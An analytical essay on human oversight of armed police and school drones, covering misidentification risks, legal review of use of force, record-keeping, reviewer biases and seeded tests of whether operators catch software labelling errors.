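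Some schools may have no officer on site to ask for permission. Georgia plans to try the drones in schools with and without their own officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. An officer elsewhere could give permission but would know little more about the scene than the operator does.

It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. The company's insurance pays up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a pepper round or flash grenade, according to The Washington Times. This may compensate a victim without establishing who made the wrong decision. A family could argue that the school district was negligent in approving the system, but Yona explains in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that the district might have legal immunity. DroneXL notes that no federal certificate covers flying inside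 a school, so only the company's own training standards apply to the operators.

State rules for police may not fill the gap either. North Dakota's requirement for a named authoriser and Illinois's ban both apply to law enforcement agencies, so a company that flies its own drones for a school may fall outside them. Florida appears on the list of states that ban armed police drones, yet it pays for drones that spray pepper gel in schools. The school safety coverage doesn't explain how the state reconciles the two.

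### An officer or pupil mistaken for the attacker

Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he feared operators might hit a fleeing pupil or mistake a police officer for the gunman.

Suppose a plain-clothes officer hears shots and runs towards them with a pistol drawn. The operator sees an armed adult without a uniform heading for the classrooms. A sharper camera would not help, because even an accurate picture of this person could show either an officer or an attacker. WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* reports the company's claim that its drones can "confirm the shooter's identity", but does not explain how.

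The siren and the order to surrender would not settle whether the person is an officer or the attacker either. An officer who expects to meet a gunman round the corner can't safely drop his pistol and lie down. If he refuses, the operator may take this as confirmation that he is the attacker. Shouting "police" into the drone's microphone would not prove that he is an officer, because the attacker could shout it too.

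Local people are the most likely to recognise him. A colleague might know his face, and a dispatcher might know that he is in the building. Police can watch the drone's video through the company's app, so one of them could warn the operator. But that person would need to be watching the right video, and the operator would need to hear the warning before using force.

If the drone comes round a corner 40 metres away and flies straight at the officer at 30 to 50 miles an hour, it reaches him in two to three seconds. Under the invented response times used earlier, only about 8% of people who recognised the mistake would react within three seconds. If the operator gives a warning first and the drone keeps its distance, the time to intervene could grow to 30 seconds or more. Most people would then react in time, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone watching knew the officer.

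A fleeing pupil could be mistaken for the attacker even though his hands are empty. He may be one of dozens of people running through a corridor, and the drone may have been sent there after a report of a boy in a dark hoodie. Attackers in schools are often pupils, so age doesn't rule anyone out. Waiting to see how a person uses an object worked for the lighter and the phone, but here somebody could be shot during the wait.

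By the five-part test, oversight of this system is much more plausible before the shooting starts than after. The operators may well have the skill to steer the drone and the means to stop it, since it uses force only when they choose to. But they lack information about who people are and the time to get it. The local officers who have that information may lack the time to pass it on, and possibly the authority to overrule the company.

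Before an attack, the school could give the control room photographs of its officers and staff, and operators could learn to look for a bright armband that plain-clothes officers would put on during one. The armband would fail if an officer forgot it or an attacker copied it, but it would let operators recognize an officer without talking to anyone. A local officer could also have a button that stops the drone directly, without a call to Austin.

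How certain an operator must be could also depend on the type of force. Pepper gel is painful, but a pupil sprayed by mistake will usually recover, and several people might die if the operator delays. An operator could therefore reasonably spray someone on weaker evidence than he would need to ram them. Reports of the drone's weight range from two to six pounds. At 60 miles an hour, it would carry roughly three to eight times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90. The injury would depend on where the drone struck and how much it crumpled, but a blow to a child's head could be serious. Even pepper gel can have grave consequences if it blinds an officer who was about to stop the attack.

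### What the school trials can show

Nine schools were due to have the drones in the 2026–27 school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona was the first to install them. Georgia's trial runs to June 2027, though WABE reported that the chosen schools were still deciding whether to take part. In mid-October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described Deltona's sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. There appear to be no reports since then of the drones confronting a real attacker anywhere.

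The trials are unlikely to change that. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by 21 May 2026. If that means about 30 a year across roughly 100,000 public schools, nine average schools together would expect one about every 370 years. High schools face a higher risk, but even at ten times the average rate, nine schools would expect one about every 37 years.

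False alarms should come much sooner and could reveal a lot about oversight. The company could record how long its operators took to realise that nobody was attacking, what persuaded them, and how close a drone came to a pupil before they realised. Florida instead plans to count violent incidents, ask people whether they feel safer, and measure response times, which could look good even if a drone reached the wrong person in 15 seconds.

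EFF points out that the demonstrations tend to show drones crashing into stationary mannequins under controlled conditions. These can show that an operator can hit a target, but not whether the operator would choose the right one. Testing that would require an exercise in which armed actors play both officers and attackers, and the operators don't know which are which.

### The knife in Sacramento County

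In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, had time to think before they used a drone to disarm a man. He was hiding in a cluttered house with a knife and had not answered negotiators. Deputies flew a drone inside and found him in a corner of the garage, apparently unconscious. They then used a strong magnet on the drone to pull the knife from his hand and flew the knife out, according to Bindman in *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*.

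Lifting a knife from someone's hand may not count as force, but it is a physical action on a person. The deputies had most of the advantages that the school operators lack. They had already found the man, he was apparently not moving, and nobody else seems to have been in danger from him. If he stirred, the operator could back the drone away and try again, limited mainly by battery life.

Waiting could still have led to harm, because an unconscious man may need a doctor, and he could have woken in alarm with a drone at his hand. The sheriff's office chose to publish video of this flight, set to the "Mission: Impossible" theme, so it may not be typical of such attempts. But it shows that a drone can sometimes remove a weapon without anyone having to hurt the person holding it.

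### Whether distance makes people more patient

Supporters of remote force argue that distance removes the main reason officers shoot early, fear for their own lives. Jason Freedman, the police chief in Grand Forks, told North Dakota legislators that drones keep officers away from a threat and reduce the risk of unnecessary escalation. Marston made a similar point in The Droning Company's *Drones May Stop School Shootings*, saying, "If we get shot, we don't care, we're just a lump of plastic."

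Taylor's experiment makes this plausible, because his officers risked being shot if they waited to see what the man had pulled out. An operator in another building could wait another second and see that it was a phone, though the department might lose a drone if the object were a gun.

But this applies only when the person endangers nobody except the police. If someone has barricaded themselves in a house without hostages, officers can stay outside and the operator can take an hour to decide. In a school shooting, a pupil may be killed in any second that the operator waits. So the argument works well for cases like the one in Sacramento County but poorly for the schools where the companies have proposed to use these drones.

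Axon estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share its analysis with The Markup. Even if the figure is right, it covers all the cases in which police could have tried a drone, including some in which the drone would have failed or arrived too late.

Critics accept that remote force is safer for police, but worry that this safety will make officers more willing to use it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by DroneXL, said that force that is easy, remote and free of risk is "going to be overused". Guariglia argued that pressing a button would be less emotionally and physically demanding for an officer than confronting a person face to face. The former Axon advisers added that people on a screen may come to seem less human, and that when a team makes the decision, each member may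 feel less responsible for it.

The evidence for this comes largely from military drones, whose operators work under different rules and often at much greater distances. No police department has used force from drones often enough to show whether its officers would behave the same way. A team could also restrain an operator if one member's job were to look for reasons to stop. Adding people will not make mistakes much easier to catch if they are all helping to find and hit the target.

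Both sides could be right about different encounters. Suppose officers in a city face 100 armed standoffs a year, shoot five people and use lesser force on another 15. With armed drones, they shoot two people and spray 33, some of whom they would previously have talked into surrendering. Supporters could point to the 60% fall in shootings, and critics to the rise in uses of force from 20 to 35.

A department could limit this growth by allowing armed drones only when an officer would otherwise be justified in shooting. Axon's original trial had roughly this limit, though most of the company's advisers still opposed the trial. North Dakota applies such a test to lethal force by ground robots, but not to pepper spray or a Taser on a drone. A department without such a limit should publish every use of force by drone, including cases in which the person had threatened nobody, alongside its count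 of shootings.

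## What review after an incident can and cannot recover

When an officer uses force after a drone operator has described the scene, the after-action review usually starts with the officer. Investigators use records and testimony to judge what people did or to learn from it. The operator may have contributed to the outcome from a desk miles away. Whether investigators examine that contribution depends on the type of review, how far back it goes and what the department recorded.

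### Who reviews a use of force

A serious use of force in the United States can lead to several inquiries, which can reach different conclusions about the same shot because they address different questions.

| Inquiry | Who decides | What they ask | How the operator's part can come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | A prosecutor, then possibly a jury | Can the state prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt? | Usually as evidence of what the officer had heard |
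| Administrative | Internal investigators and the police chief | Did an employee probably break department policy? | The operator can face discipline or retraining, if a policy covers the mistake |
| Review board | Senior officers, civilians or both, depending on the city | Did the force, and often the tactics, comply with policy? | The board can examine the operator's choices and recommend changes |
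| Civil lawsuit | A judge or jury | Did an official probably violate somebody's rights? | As evidence, or in a claim that the city trained its staff badly |

Criminal charges against police officers who kill someone are rare. According to NOISE Omaha's *New Bodycam Research* (2020), police kill about 900 to 1,000 people a year, but only 98 non-federal officers were arrested for fatal on-duty shootings between 2005 and 2019, or roughly one arrest for every 140 to 150 deaths. Many of the killings were probably lawful and some were not shootings, so the ratio alone does not show that prosecutors are too lenient. At trial, both sides may call experts on what a reasonable officer would do. *You don't need a rocket scientist to figure out what could happen* (2024), a study of testimony in such trials, argues that these experts use "a veneer of science" to promote particular ideas of reasonableness.

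Departments usually separate the criminal and administrative inquiries. A department can order its employees to answer questions or lose their jobs, but since the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in Garrity v. New Jersey, prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. An operator may therefore explain a mistake fully to internal investigators and say nothing to the prosecutor. An operator who works for a private company, such as someone in another city flying a drone inside a school, is outside the police disciplinary system.

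Department policy can be stricter than the law, but it often leaves gaps. The law professors Garrett and Stoughton (2017) reviewed the policies of large American police agencies and found that many did not require officers to give a warning before using force, even when they had time. Drone policies may have a similar gap. CJTTEC compared the drone policies of Montgomery County, Brookhaven and Chula Vista. Its summary covers privacy, permitted and prohibited uses, and data retention, but not how an operator should describe a possible weapon or correct an earlier description. If a department has no rule about this, an operator can call a phone a gun without breaking policy.

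Review boards can examine tactics, training and equipment as well as the shot itself. In the Petit case, the board could criticise how the officers communicated even though the district attorney found the shooting reasonable.

Civil lawsuits could expose weaknesses in a whole drone programme, but Garrett and Stoughton explain that these suits tend to focus on individual officers. A city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, custom or training caused the violation. One operator's bad description would rarely be enough to prove that. A family would have a better case if it could show that the city knew operators often made such mistakes and did nothing, but if the department does not count the mistakes, the family may have no records to rely on.

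### The split second and what came before it

American courts judge police use of force by asking whether it was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. The Supreme Court set this standard in Graham v. Connor in 1989 and told judges to allow for the fact that officers "are often forced to make split-second judgments". By 2014, federal courts had repeated the Court's description of tense, rapidly changing encounters more than 2,300 times, according to Garrett and Stoughton.

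The facts of Graham hardly fit that description. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, had hurried in and out of a shop while having an insulin reaction. Officers thought he was drunk, ignored his pleas for sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. Garrett and Stoughton point out that the officers had plenty of time to check whether he was diabetic. The Supreme Court set the standard without deciding whether the force was reasonable.

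*Graham v. Connor* also bars courts from judging officers with hindsight. *Part II*, a training page from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), explains that a court should neither blame an officer for not knowing that Graham had done nothing wrong nor excuse the officer if Graham later turned out to have a violent record.

James Fyfe, a criminologist and former New York police lieutenant, objected to what he called the "split-second syndrome", in which reviewers excuse a shooting because the officer had no time to do anything else in the last instant. But officers often cause that time pressure themselves, for example by leaving cover or running up to someone who may be armed. Fyfe wanted reviewers to judge those earlier choices too.

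A distant drone operator can help create a situation in which people have only a split second to decide. If the operator reports that a man has a gun, officers may arrive with their own guns drawn and shout orders, and he may have a second to react correctly. Suggesting that the officers stop round the corner may give everyone several minutes. A review that begins when the man raises his hand will miss how the operator affected the time available.

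The closest parallel in the major Supreme Court cases may be a supervisor's part in Scott v. Harris (2007), which concerned a car chase in Georgia. A deputy asked by radio for permission to force a fleeing driver off the road. His supervisor told him to "take him out" but, according to an expert in the case, did not know the speed, the road conditions or other circumstances. The deputy had no training in the manoeuvre, and the crash left the driver quadriplegic. The Court found the force reasonable and, as Garrett and Stoughton complain, did not discuss the deputy's lack of training or the supervisor's lack of information.

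Some lower courts went further and considered only the moment of threat. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill, and Barnes died. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

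The Supreme Court held that the inquiry "has no time limit". The moment of the shot will often matter most, but earlier events can change how a reasonable officer would understand it, which can help either side. In an earlier case, Plumhoff v. Rickard, five minutes of reckless driving helped justify shooting at a car that had almost stopped.

The Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer that they created the dangerous situation. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake should not lose the right to self-defence. This has some merit, since the danger is real even if the officer caused it. But the argument is weaker as an objection to Fyfe, because a department can accept that the officer had to fire at the end and still discipline or retrain whoever made that necessary.

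Suppose an officer shoots a man who raises a phone. After Barnes, a court should consider the drone operator's earlier description if the officer had heard it.

- If the operator had reported a gun, that report makes the officer's fear look more reasonable.
- If the operator had corrected the report and the officer had acknowledged the correction, the same shot becomes much harder to justify.
- If the operator had tried to correct it but the channel was busy, the court would still judge the officer as someone who expected a gun.

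In the first and third cases, the court may well find for the officer, perhaps rightly. But the failure of oversight is just as serious whether or not the officer acted lawfully. Someone other than the court has to ask why the operator reported a gun, or why the correction never got through. Departments should review the operator's work separately, even when prosecutors clear the officer.

### How often reviews find fault, and whether conduct changes

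There appears to be no national figure for how often review boards find police shootings outside policy. The nearest large count covers complaints. Matthew Hickman's *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force* (2006), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, found that large police agencies received more than 26,000 complaints about force in 2002. Agencies sustained about 8% of those they resolved, meaning they found enough evidence to justify discipline. In about a third, they found too little evidence to decide.

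An 8% rate does not mean that the other 92% of uses of force were proper. We also can't learn much from it about shootings, which departments generally investigate whether or not anyone complains. For drone calls, the large share of undecided cases may be more useful, because better recordings could settle some of them. But a person wrongly stopped at gunpoint may never learn that a drone operator had described his phone as a gun, so he would not know to complain.

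The best-known evidence that review can change conduct also comes from Fyfe. In 1972 New York's police department narrowed its rules on shooting and set up a board to review every case in which an officer fired a gun. Fyfe found in *Administrative Interventions on Police Shooting Discretion* (1979) that the number of officers firing their weapons fell by about 30%, with no apparent rise in injuries to officers.

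This result is encouraging, but New York introduced the rules and the board together, and Fyfe compared the city with its own past. Either change could have caused the fall, or something else happening in the city might have contributed. The most plausible lesson is that review works when it has a clear rule to enforce. Nobody seems to have studied whether reviewing drone operators changes what they later tell officers.

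Review could also make operators worse at their jobs. If a department punishes every report of a gun that turns out to be a phone but never notices operators who stayed silent, operators will learn to say less. A fair review has to count missed weapons and late warnings as well, and accept "I cannot tell" as a good answer when the picture does not show enough.

### What a drone incident needs on record

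Drone systems already record video, audio and flight data, which show where the drone flew and what its camera captured. To review the operator's judgement, investigators also need to know what the operator saw and did.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original video from the drone | What the camera could have revealed |
| A recording of the operator's screen | What was actually visible, at what zoom and in which window |
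| Software labels, with times, confidence scores and software version | Whether "weapon" appeared before the operator reported one |
| Radio audio and every press of the transmit key | What the operator said, and when a correction failed to go out |
| Commands, approvals, refusals and expired proposals | What the operator tried to do and who had control |
| Delays in the picture and in commands | How old the picture was when the operator reacted |
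| The difference between each device's clock and a common time | Which event came first |

The original video can show more or less detail than the screen recording. Suppose the drone stores full-HD video but, because of a weak connection, sends the operator a picture with half as many pixels across. The phone that was 29 pixels long in the earlier example would be about 15 pixels long on the operator's screen. A reviewer who watched only the stored file might conclude that any competent operator would have recognised the phone. A reviewer could also underestimate what the operator saw if the stored video is zoomed out and the operator had a second window showing a close-up.

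Radio recordings have a similar gap. In the altered taco shop call, a recording of the busy channel might contain only the other unit's transmission, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the operator never tried to correct the report. The console should therefore record the operator's microphone and each press of the transmit key, as well as what went out on the air.

Drone software may let one person take over the controls from another. Without a log of each handover, a reviewer may blame the person at the desk when shots were fired for a description that a colleague gave two minutes earlier. Police in Redmond, Washington, fly both Skydio and BRINC drones and manage each type with its own software, according to CJTTEC. If both types flew to the same incident, investigators would also have to combine two sets of logs.

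Combining the records requires synchronized clocks. Suppose a correction goes out one second before an officer fires, but the radio recorder's clock is two seconds ahead of the body camera's. The correction will appear to have come one second after the shot. In the Petit shooting, all three shots came within 1.41 seconds, so a two-second error could change who seems to have fired first.

A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day (0.00002 × 86,400 seconds), or 12 seconds a week. Departments can avoid most of this drift by setting every device automatically from a common source, such as satellite time, and recording when each was last set.

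Investigators can sometimes correct bad timestamps by finding one event in two recordings, such as a radio message that an officer's body camera also picked up. They can also use gunshots, but must allow for distance because sound takes about 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres. They must also allow for delay in the video link. If the delay was half a second, the operator saw something that happened at 12:00:10.0 at 12:00:10.5, and could only start reacting to it then.

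More recording has drawbacks. A log of every mouse click and hesitation could be used to rank staff, and video of people's gardens is sensitive even when it helps a reviewer. A department could keep detailed logs from ordinary flights for only a few weeks, restrict who may see them, and automatically preserve the logs from any flight where someone uses force or files a complaint.

### Who else can see the video

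A California dispute has partly settled whether the public can obtain such recordings. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of La Prensa San Diego, asked Chula Vista for all the video its police drones recorded that March. A trial court let the city withhold all of it as investigatory records. EFF reported that the state's Court of Appeal rejected this blanket withholding in December 2023.

The Court of Appeal held that the exemption depends on the purpose of each recording, as Best Best & Krieger's *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case* explains. Police may withhold video that is part of an investigation or that they recorded to find out whether someone had broken the law. They cannot use the exemption for video of a purely factual inquiry, such as one into a water leak or a stranded motorist. In April 2024, the California Supreme Court refused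 to hear the city's appeal.

In May 2025 a judge ordered the city to release some of the videos, according to La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025). The city council voted in July to appeal again. The City of Chula Vista (2025) argued that part of the ruling conflicted with laws protecting private information held by police. In August the California Supreme Court declined for a second time to review the case. McNabb (2025) explains in *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case* that this leaves police departments to assess their footage case by case.

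The videos this makes easiest to obtain are often the wrong ones for judging operators, because they show calls that involved no suspected crime, where a mistaken description is least likely to get someone shot. A separate California law generally requires police to release recordings of shootings, and of other force that causes death or serious injury, within 45 days, although they can delay this in some circumstances. That leaves out calls on which an operator wrongly reported a gun and officers handcuffed a man at gunpoint but did not hurt him. Police could probably withhold that video as investigatory, even though outsiders might learn most from these calls.

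Video would not be enough without the radio audio, because a viewer could see that the man was holding a phone but could not hear what the operator called it. A department worried about privacy could blur the people and houses and release the video with a transcript of the operator's words.

### How reviewers misjudge video

Even with complete records, reviewers can misjudge how much time people had and what they meant to do, for example when they watch video in slow motion. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments in which 1,610 people watched surveillance video of a murder or violent contact in professional football. People who saw an action in slow motion tended to think it more intentional than people who saw it at regular speed, partly because they felt the person had had longer to act.

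People who watched a video of a shooting in slow motion thought the gunman had more time to assess the situation than people who watched at regular speed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the time he had at 69 in slow motion and 55 at regular speed. When the researchers used the responses to simulate 1,000 juries, 150 agreed unanimously that the gunman meant to kill based on the slow-motion responses, compared with 39 based on the regular-speed ones.

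The jump from 39 to 150 makes the effect on each viewer look larger than it was. If 12 jurors decide independently, the chance of a unanimous verdict is each juror's chance of reaching that verdict raised to the 12th power. The simulated results then correspond to about 76% of individuals finding intent at regular speed and 85% in slow motion, which is still a worrying difference when someone's freedom depends on it.

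*Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, in Chicago Booth Review, reports that slow-motion viewers still felt the gunman had more time even when they knew how much had passed. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to the abstract reproduced in Bownds (2016), *Slow motion increases perceived intent*.

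Studies of football referees have had mixed results on whether slow-motion video affects their judgements. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose more severe punishments after watching slow-motion clips. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in how elite officials scored intent. It suggests that training may matter, but limits its result to people with great experience of very specific technical judgements. A specialist investigator might be less affected by slow motion than a juror, but few investigators have watched many drone incidents.

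In a drone case, slow motion could make everyone look more deliberate. The man may seem to raise the phone on purpose, the officer to choose to shoot, and the operator to have had plenty of time to speak. If the phone was recognisable for two seconds, a reviewer watching at quarter speed sees it for eight. Reviewers should first watch the recording of the operator's screen at normal speed and write down what they could identify before slowing it down.

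Camera position also affects how people judge an officer's actions. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 people, using both staged and real police videos. Viewers judged an officer's actions less intentional when they watched body-camera footage than when they watched dashboard-camera footage of the same incident. Pacific Standard's *How Do Body Cameras Influence Our Judgment of Blame?* reports that in one experiment, body-camera viewers also blamed the officer less and recommended a lighter punishment. The first study in *Look there!*, by Jones, Crozier and Strange, had consistent results.

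Turner and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how visible the person is. A body camera hardly shows the officer wearing it. In a version where the wearer's arms and legs regularly came into view, viewers judged intent about equally from both cameras, according to Courthouse News. Across all 26 videos in the experiments, only the share of time the person was on screen predicted how intentional viewers thought the actions were.

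Nobody seems to have tested this with video from above. If the finding carries over, drone video should make both the officer and the suspect look more responsible than video from the officer's body camera would, because it shows their whole bodies. The effect could be weaker from a drone, though, because people look small from 200 feet up. The operator never appears in the drone's video, so viewers may overlook the operator's role in sending the officer in unless they hear the radio audio at the same time. Researchers could test these predictions by filming one staged encounter with a body camera, a fixed camera and a drone, and randomly assigning each viewer to one of the videos.

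Viewers can also disagree because of who they are. In Scott v. Harris, the majority of the Supreme Court concluded from dashboard video that no reasonable jury could accept the driver's account. Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested that in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009) by showing the chase to about 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court that the driver posed a deadly danger and that the force police used was justified. But Black viewers, people with low incomes, liberals and Democrats were more likely to side with the driver.

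This disagreement shows that when all members of a review board interpret a video the same way, other reasonable interpretations may remain, particularly if the members are alike. It does not show which group was right. People should disagree less on narrow factual questions, such as whether a hand went above the waist, than on whether a movement was threatening.

**Knowing how the incident ended** may distort a review most of all. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge in case of flooding, and 24% said it should. Others received the same evidence but were also told that the city had not done so and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57% found the city negligent. Telling participants to guard against hindsight did not noticeably help.

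Graham's rule against hindsight is an instruction of the same kind, so it may reduce hindsight bias less than courts hope. A reviewer who knows that the man had a phone will probably find the phone easier to see in the video. The reviewer may also blame an operator for not correcting a report that nobody could reasonably have doubted at the time. If the man did have a gun, the bias favours the operator, and the reviewer may mistake a lucky guess for skill.

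A department could limit this by giving the recordings to a reviewer who does not know what happened. The reviewer would watch the operator's screen up to the first description, stop, and write down what was in the man's hand and how certain that was. The department would mix the incident with a dozen uneventful flights to keep the reviewer from assuming the worst. This would work poorly for a shooting that had been on television, but well for most other cases.

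### What officers and operators remember

Investigators rely on memory to fill the gaps in the recordings, but people often misremember important details of a shooting. In *Memory and the Operational Witness* (2016), Lorraine Hope and colleagues tested 76 police officers in pairs. One officer in each pair was armed and had to respond to a simulated confrontation with an armed man, while the other only watched. The officers who had to respond reported fewer correct details about the critical phase. Almost a fifth of all the officers said the man had pointed a weapon at them, although it stayed in his waistband during that phase.

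Real shootings also change what officers hear. For *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings*, Klinger (2001) interviewed 80 officers about 113 shootings. They recalled muffled or absent sounds in about four-fifths of the incidents and events seeming to slow down in more than half. These accounts are also memories, so they do not prove exactly what the officers perceived at the time. But they suggest that an officer may honestly say that no correction came, even when the recording shows that his radio received one.

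Operators are safe at a desk, which should help their memory. But they may have been flying two other drones and described four similar men that evening. They will also have talked to colleagues, and may have seen the news, before anyone interviews them. Once an operator has watched sharp video showing that an object was a phone, it is hard to recall how it first looked. An operator who called it a gun also has a motive to remember the picture as blurred.

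An investigator can reduce the video's influence on the operator's account by asking for that account first, then playing the screen recording, asking for additions or corrections, and keeping both versions. Starting with the video would produce a more accurate description of the scene but destroy much of the evidence about what the operator had noticed. Some officers regard this order as a trap, since lawyers may present any difference between the two accounts as a lie. Research on memory supports the officers' view that such differences can be honest, and departments should tell reviewers to expect them.

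Eye-tracking at the drone desk would show whether the operator looked at the man's hand. But people can look straight at an object without noticing it, so this would be only partial evidence of what the operator noticed.

### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Review is best at recovering the order of events, the commands people gave and whether anyone broke a written rule. It is much less able to recover what an operator noticed or would have done with more time. The shooting of Dmitri Hochstatter, who had aimed a pistol at a San Francisco police drone, shows the difference because police released both drone and body-camera video. Mission Local described the last seconds of the shooting.

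| Time | What the recordings establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds before the first shot | The officer on the deck tells a colleague that he can see only Hochstatter's right hand | Whether the drone operator heard this or could see more |
| First shot | A gunshot sounds and a piece of the fence flies off | Who fired |
| About 1 second later | The officer fires four shots | Whether he thought he was returning fire |
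| Just afterwards | An officer reports by radio that Hochstatter fired into the air and hit his own arm | What that officer had seen |

The order of events is fairly clear and may help establish who fired the disputed first shot. There was one shot and then four more, which matches the five rifle casings police found and fits the lawyer's claim that Hochstatter never fired. But several officers reported that he fired first, and searchers could have missed a pistol casing in an overgrown garden. Police did not test his hands for gunshot residue because of the medical emergency, according to their chief.

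Investigators could learn more about where the first shot came from by comparing the sound in two body cameras. Officers were on two neighbouring properties, so each shot reached their microphones at slightly different times. Suppose the officer's last four shots all reached a second camera 0.09 seconds after his own, because it was about 30 metres further away. If the first shot shows the same difference, it probably came from his position too, since a shot from the fence would usually produce a different one. The cameras' clocks do not need to agree, because any error would be the same for all five shots. The method requires both cameras to have recorded continuously and nobody to have moved far, and echoes from the houses could make the result less clear.

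Reviewers can also use the recordings to check whether officers followed policy. On the released video, officers began shouting "Drop the gun!" only after the shots. The police chief acknowledged that they gave no warning beforehand but said the shooting followed department policy, which does not require officers to wait for a suspect to fire. A review board could still ask whether officers had time to warn Hochstatter earlier, since they had been discussing how to talk to him and did not think he knew they were there.

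Whether a reviewer concludes that the operator could have helped depends on how early the review begins, as Fyfe argued about officers. In the earlier example, a correction needed ten seconds to reach an officer, but only nine were available after the officer mentioned the hand. By this estimate, an operator who first thought of speaking at that point was too late. But an hour passed between the 911 call and the shots. If the drone's video showed earlier that Hochstatter was aiming at the drone and not at the neighbours, the operator may have had many minutes to explain this or move the drone away.

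Complete logs would show whether the operator spoke, zoomed in or moved the drone, but not whether the operator realised that the officer might misread the pistol's direction. An interviewer could ask, but by then the operator would know that the officer had fired, and might sincerely remember a worry as much clearer than it was. Nobody can tell from one incident whether the operator would have given a warning with another ten seconds.

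A review cannot undo Hochstatter's wound either. It might lead to compensation, or to changes that would help the next person, such as a better rule about flying near someone who is armed or a loudspeaker on every drone.

If the man had put the pistol down a minute earlier, probably nobody would have reviewed the operator's work. Departments could find some of these harmless errors by reviewing ordinary flights at random. If 3% of flights contained a wrong description, a random sample of 100 would include an average of three, with a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97^100). But a reviewer can recognise a wrong description only by finding out what the person was holding, and on many uneventful calls the person leaves with the object and nobody learns what it was.

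## Testing whether operators catch errors

In a seeded test, an examiner inserts an error into an operator's work, such as a phone labeled "weapon", and checks whether the operator catches it. Unlike in a review of ordinary flights, the examiner knows the right answer in advance.

Few organisations test their human checkers this way. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a small study in which experts judged deceptive cyber-threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct evidence.

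### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose the software at a drone desk makes 1,000 proposals, such as labelling an object or choosing a car to follow, and 20 of them are wrong. An operator who approves everything makes the right decision 98% of the time and catches nothing. A more careful operator might produce these results:

| | Operator stops it | Operator approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong proposals | 16 | 4 |
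| 980 right proposals | 29 | 951 |

The careful operator is right on 967 proposals, or 96.7%, and so has a lower overall score than the colleague who checks nothing. Two other rates show the difference between them:

- wrong proposals stopped ÷ all wrong proposals = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%
- right proposals stopped ÷ all right proposals = 29 ÷ 980 = 3%

An operator who approves every proposal refuses 0% of the wrong ones and 0% of the right ones. An operator who refuses 30% of proposals at random refuses about 30% of each, so catching errors shows skill only if the operator also approves most of the right proposals.

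Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, and the standard measure of skill in such tasks combines the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(wrong proposals stopped) − *z*(right proposals stopped)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The careful operator scores 0.84 − (−1.88), or about 2.7. A colleague who stops 90% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones scores about 2.6. The colleague catches more errors by refusing more proposals of both kinds, but is no better at telling them apart. A department may still prefer the colleague on calls where a delay does little harm.

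### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Wolfe later gave an example that happens to match the 20 errors in 1,000 above. When 20 of 40 bag X-rays show weapons, a typical person in his experiments misses about four of them, WBUR (2011) reported. When 20 of 1,000 do, that person misses eight or nine. An operator who stops 16 of 20 wrong labels in a drill where half the labels are wrong might therefore stop only 11 or 12 in real work.

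Even rarer targets may be harder to catch. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The most useful study for designing tests is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe secretly added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, but lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation because the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real.

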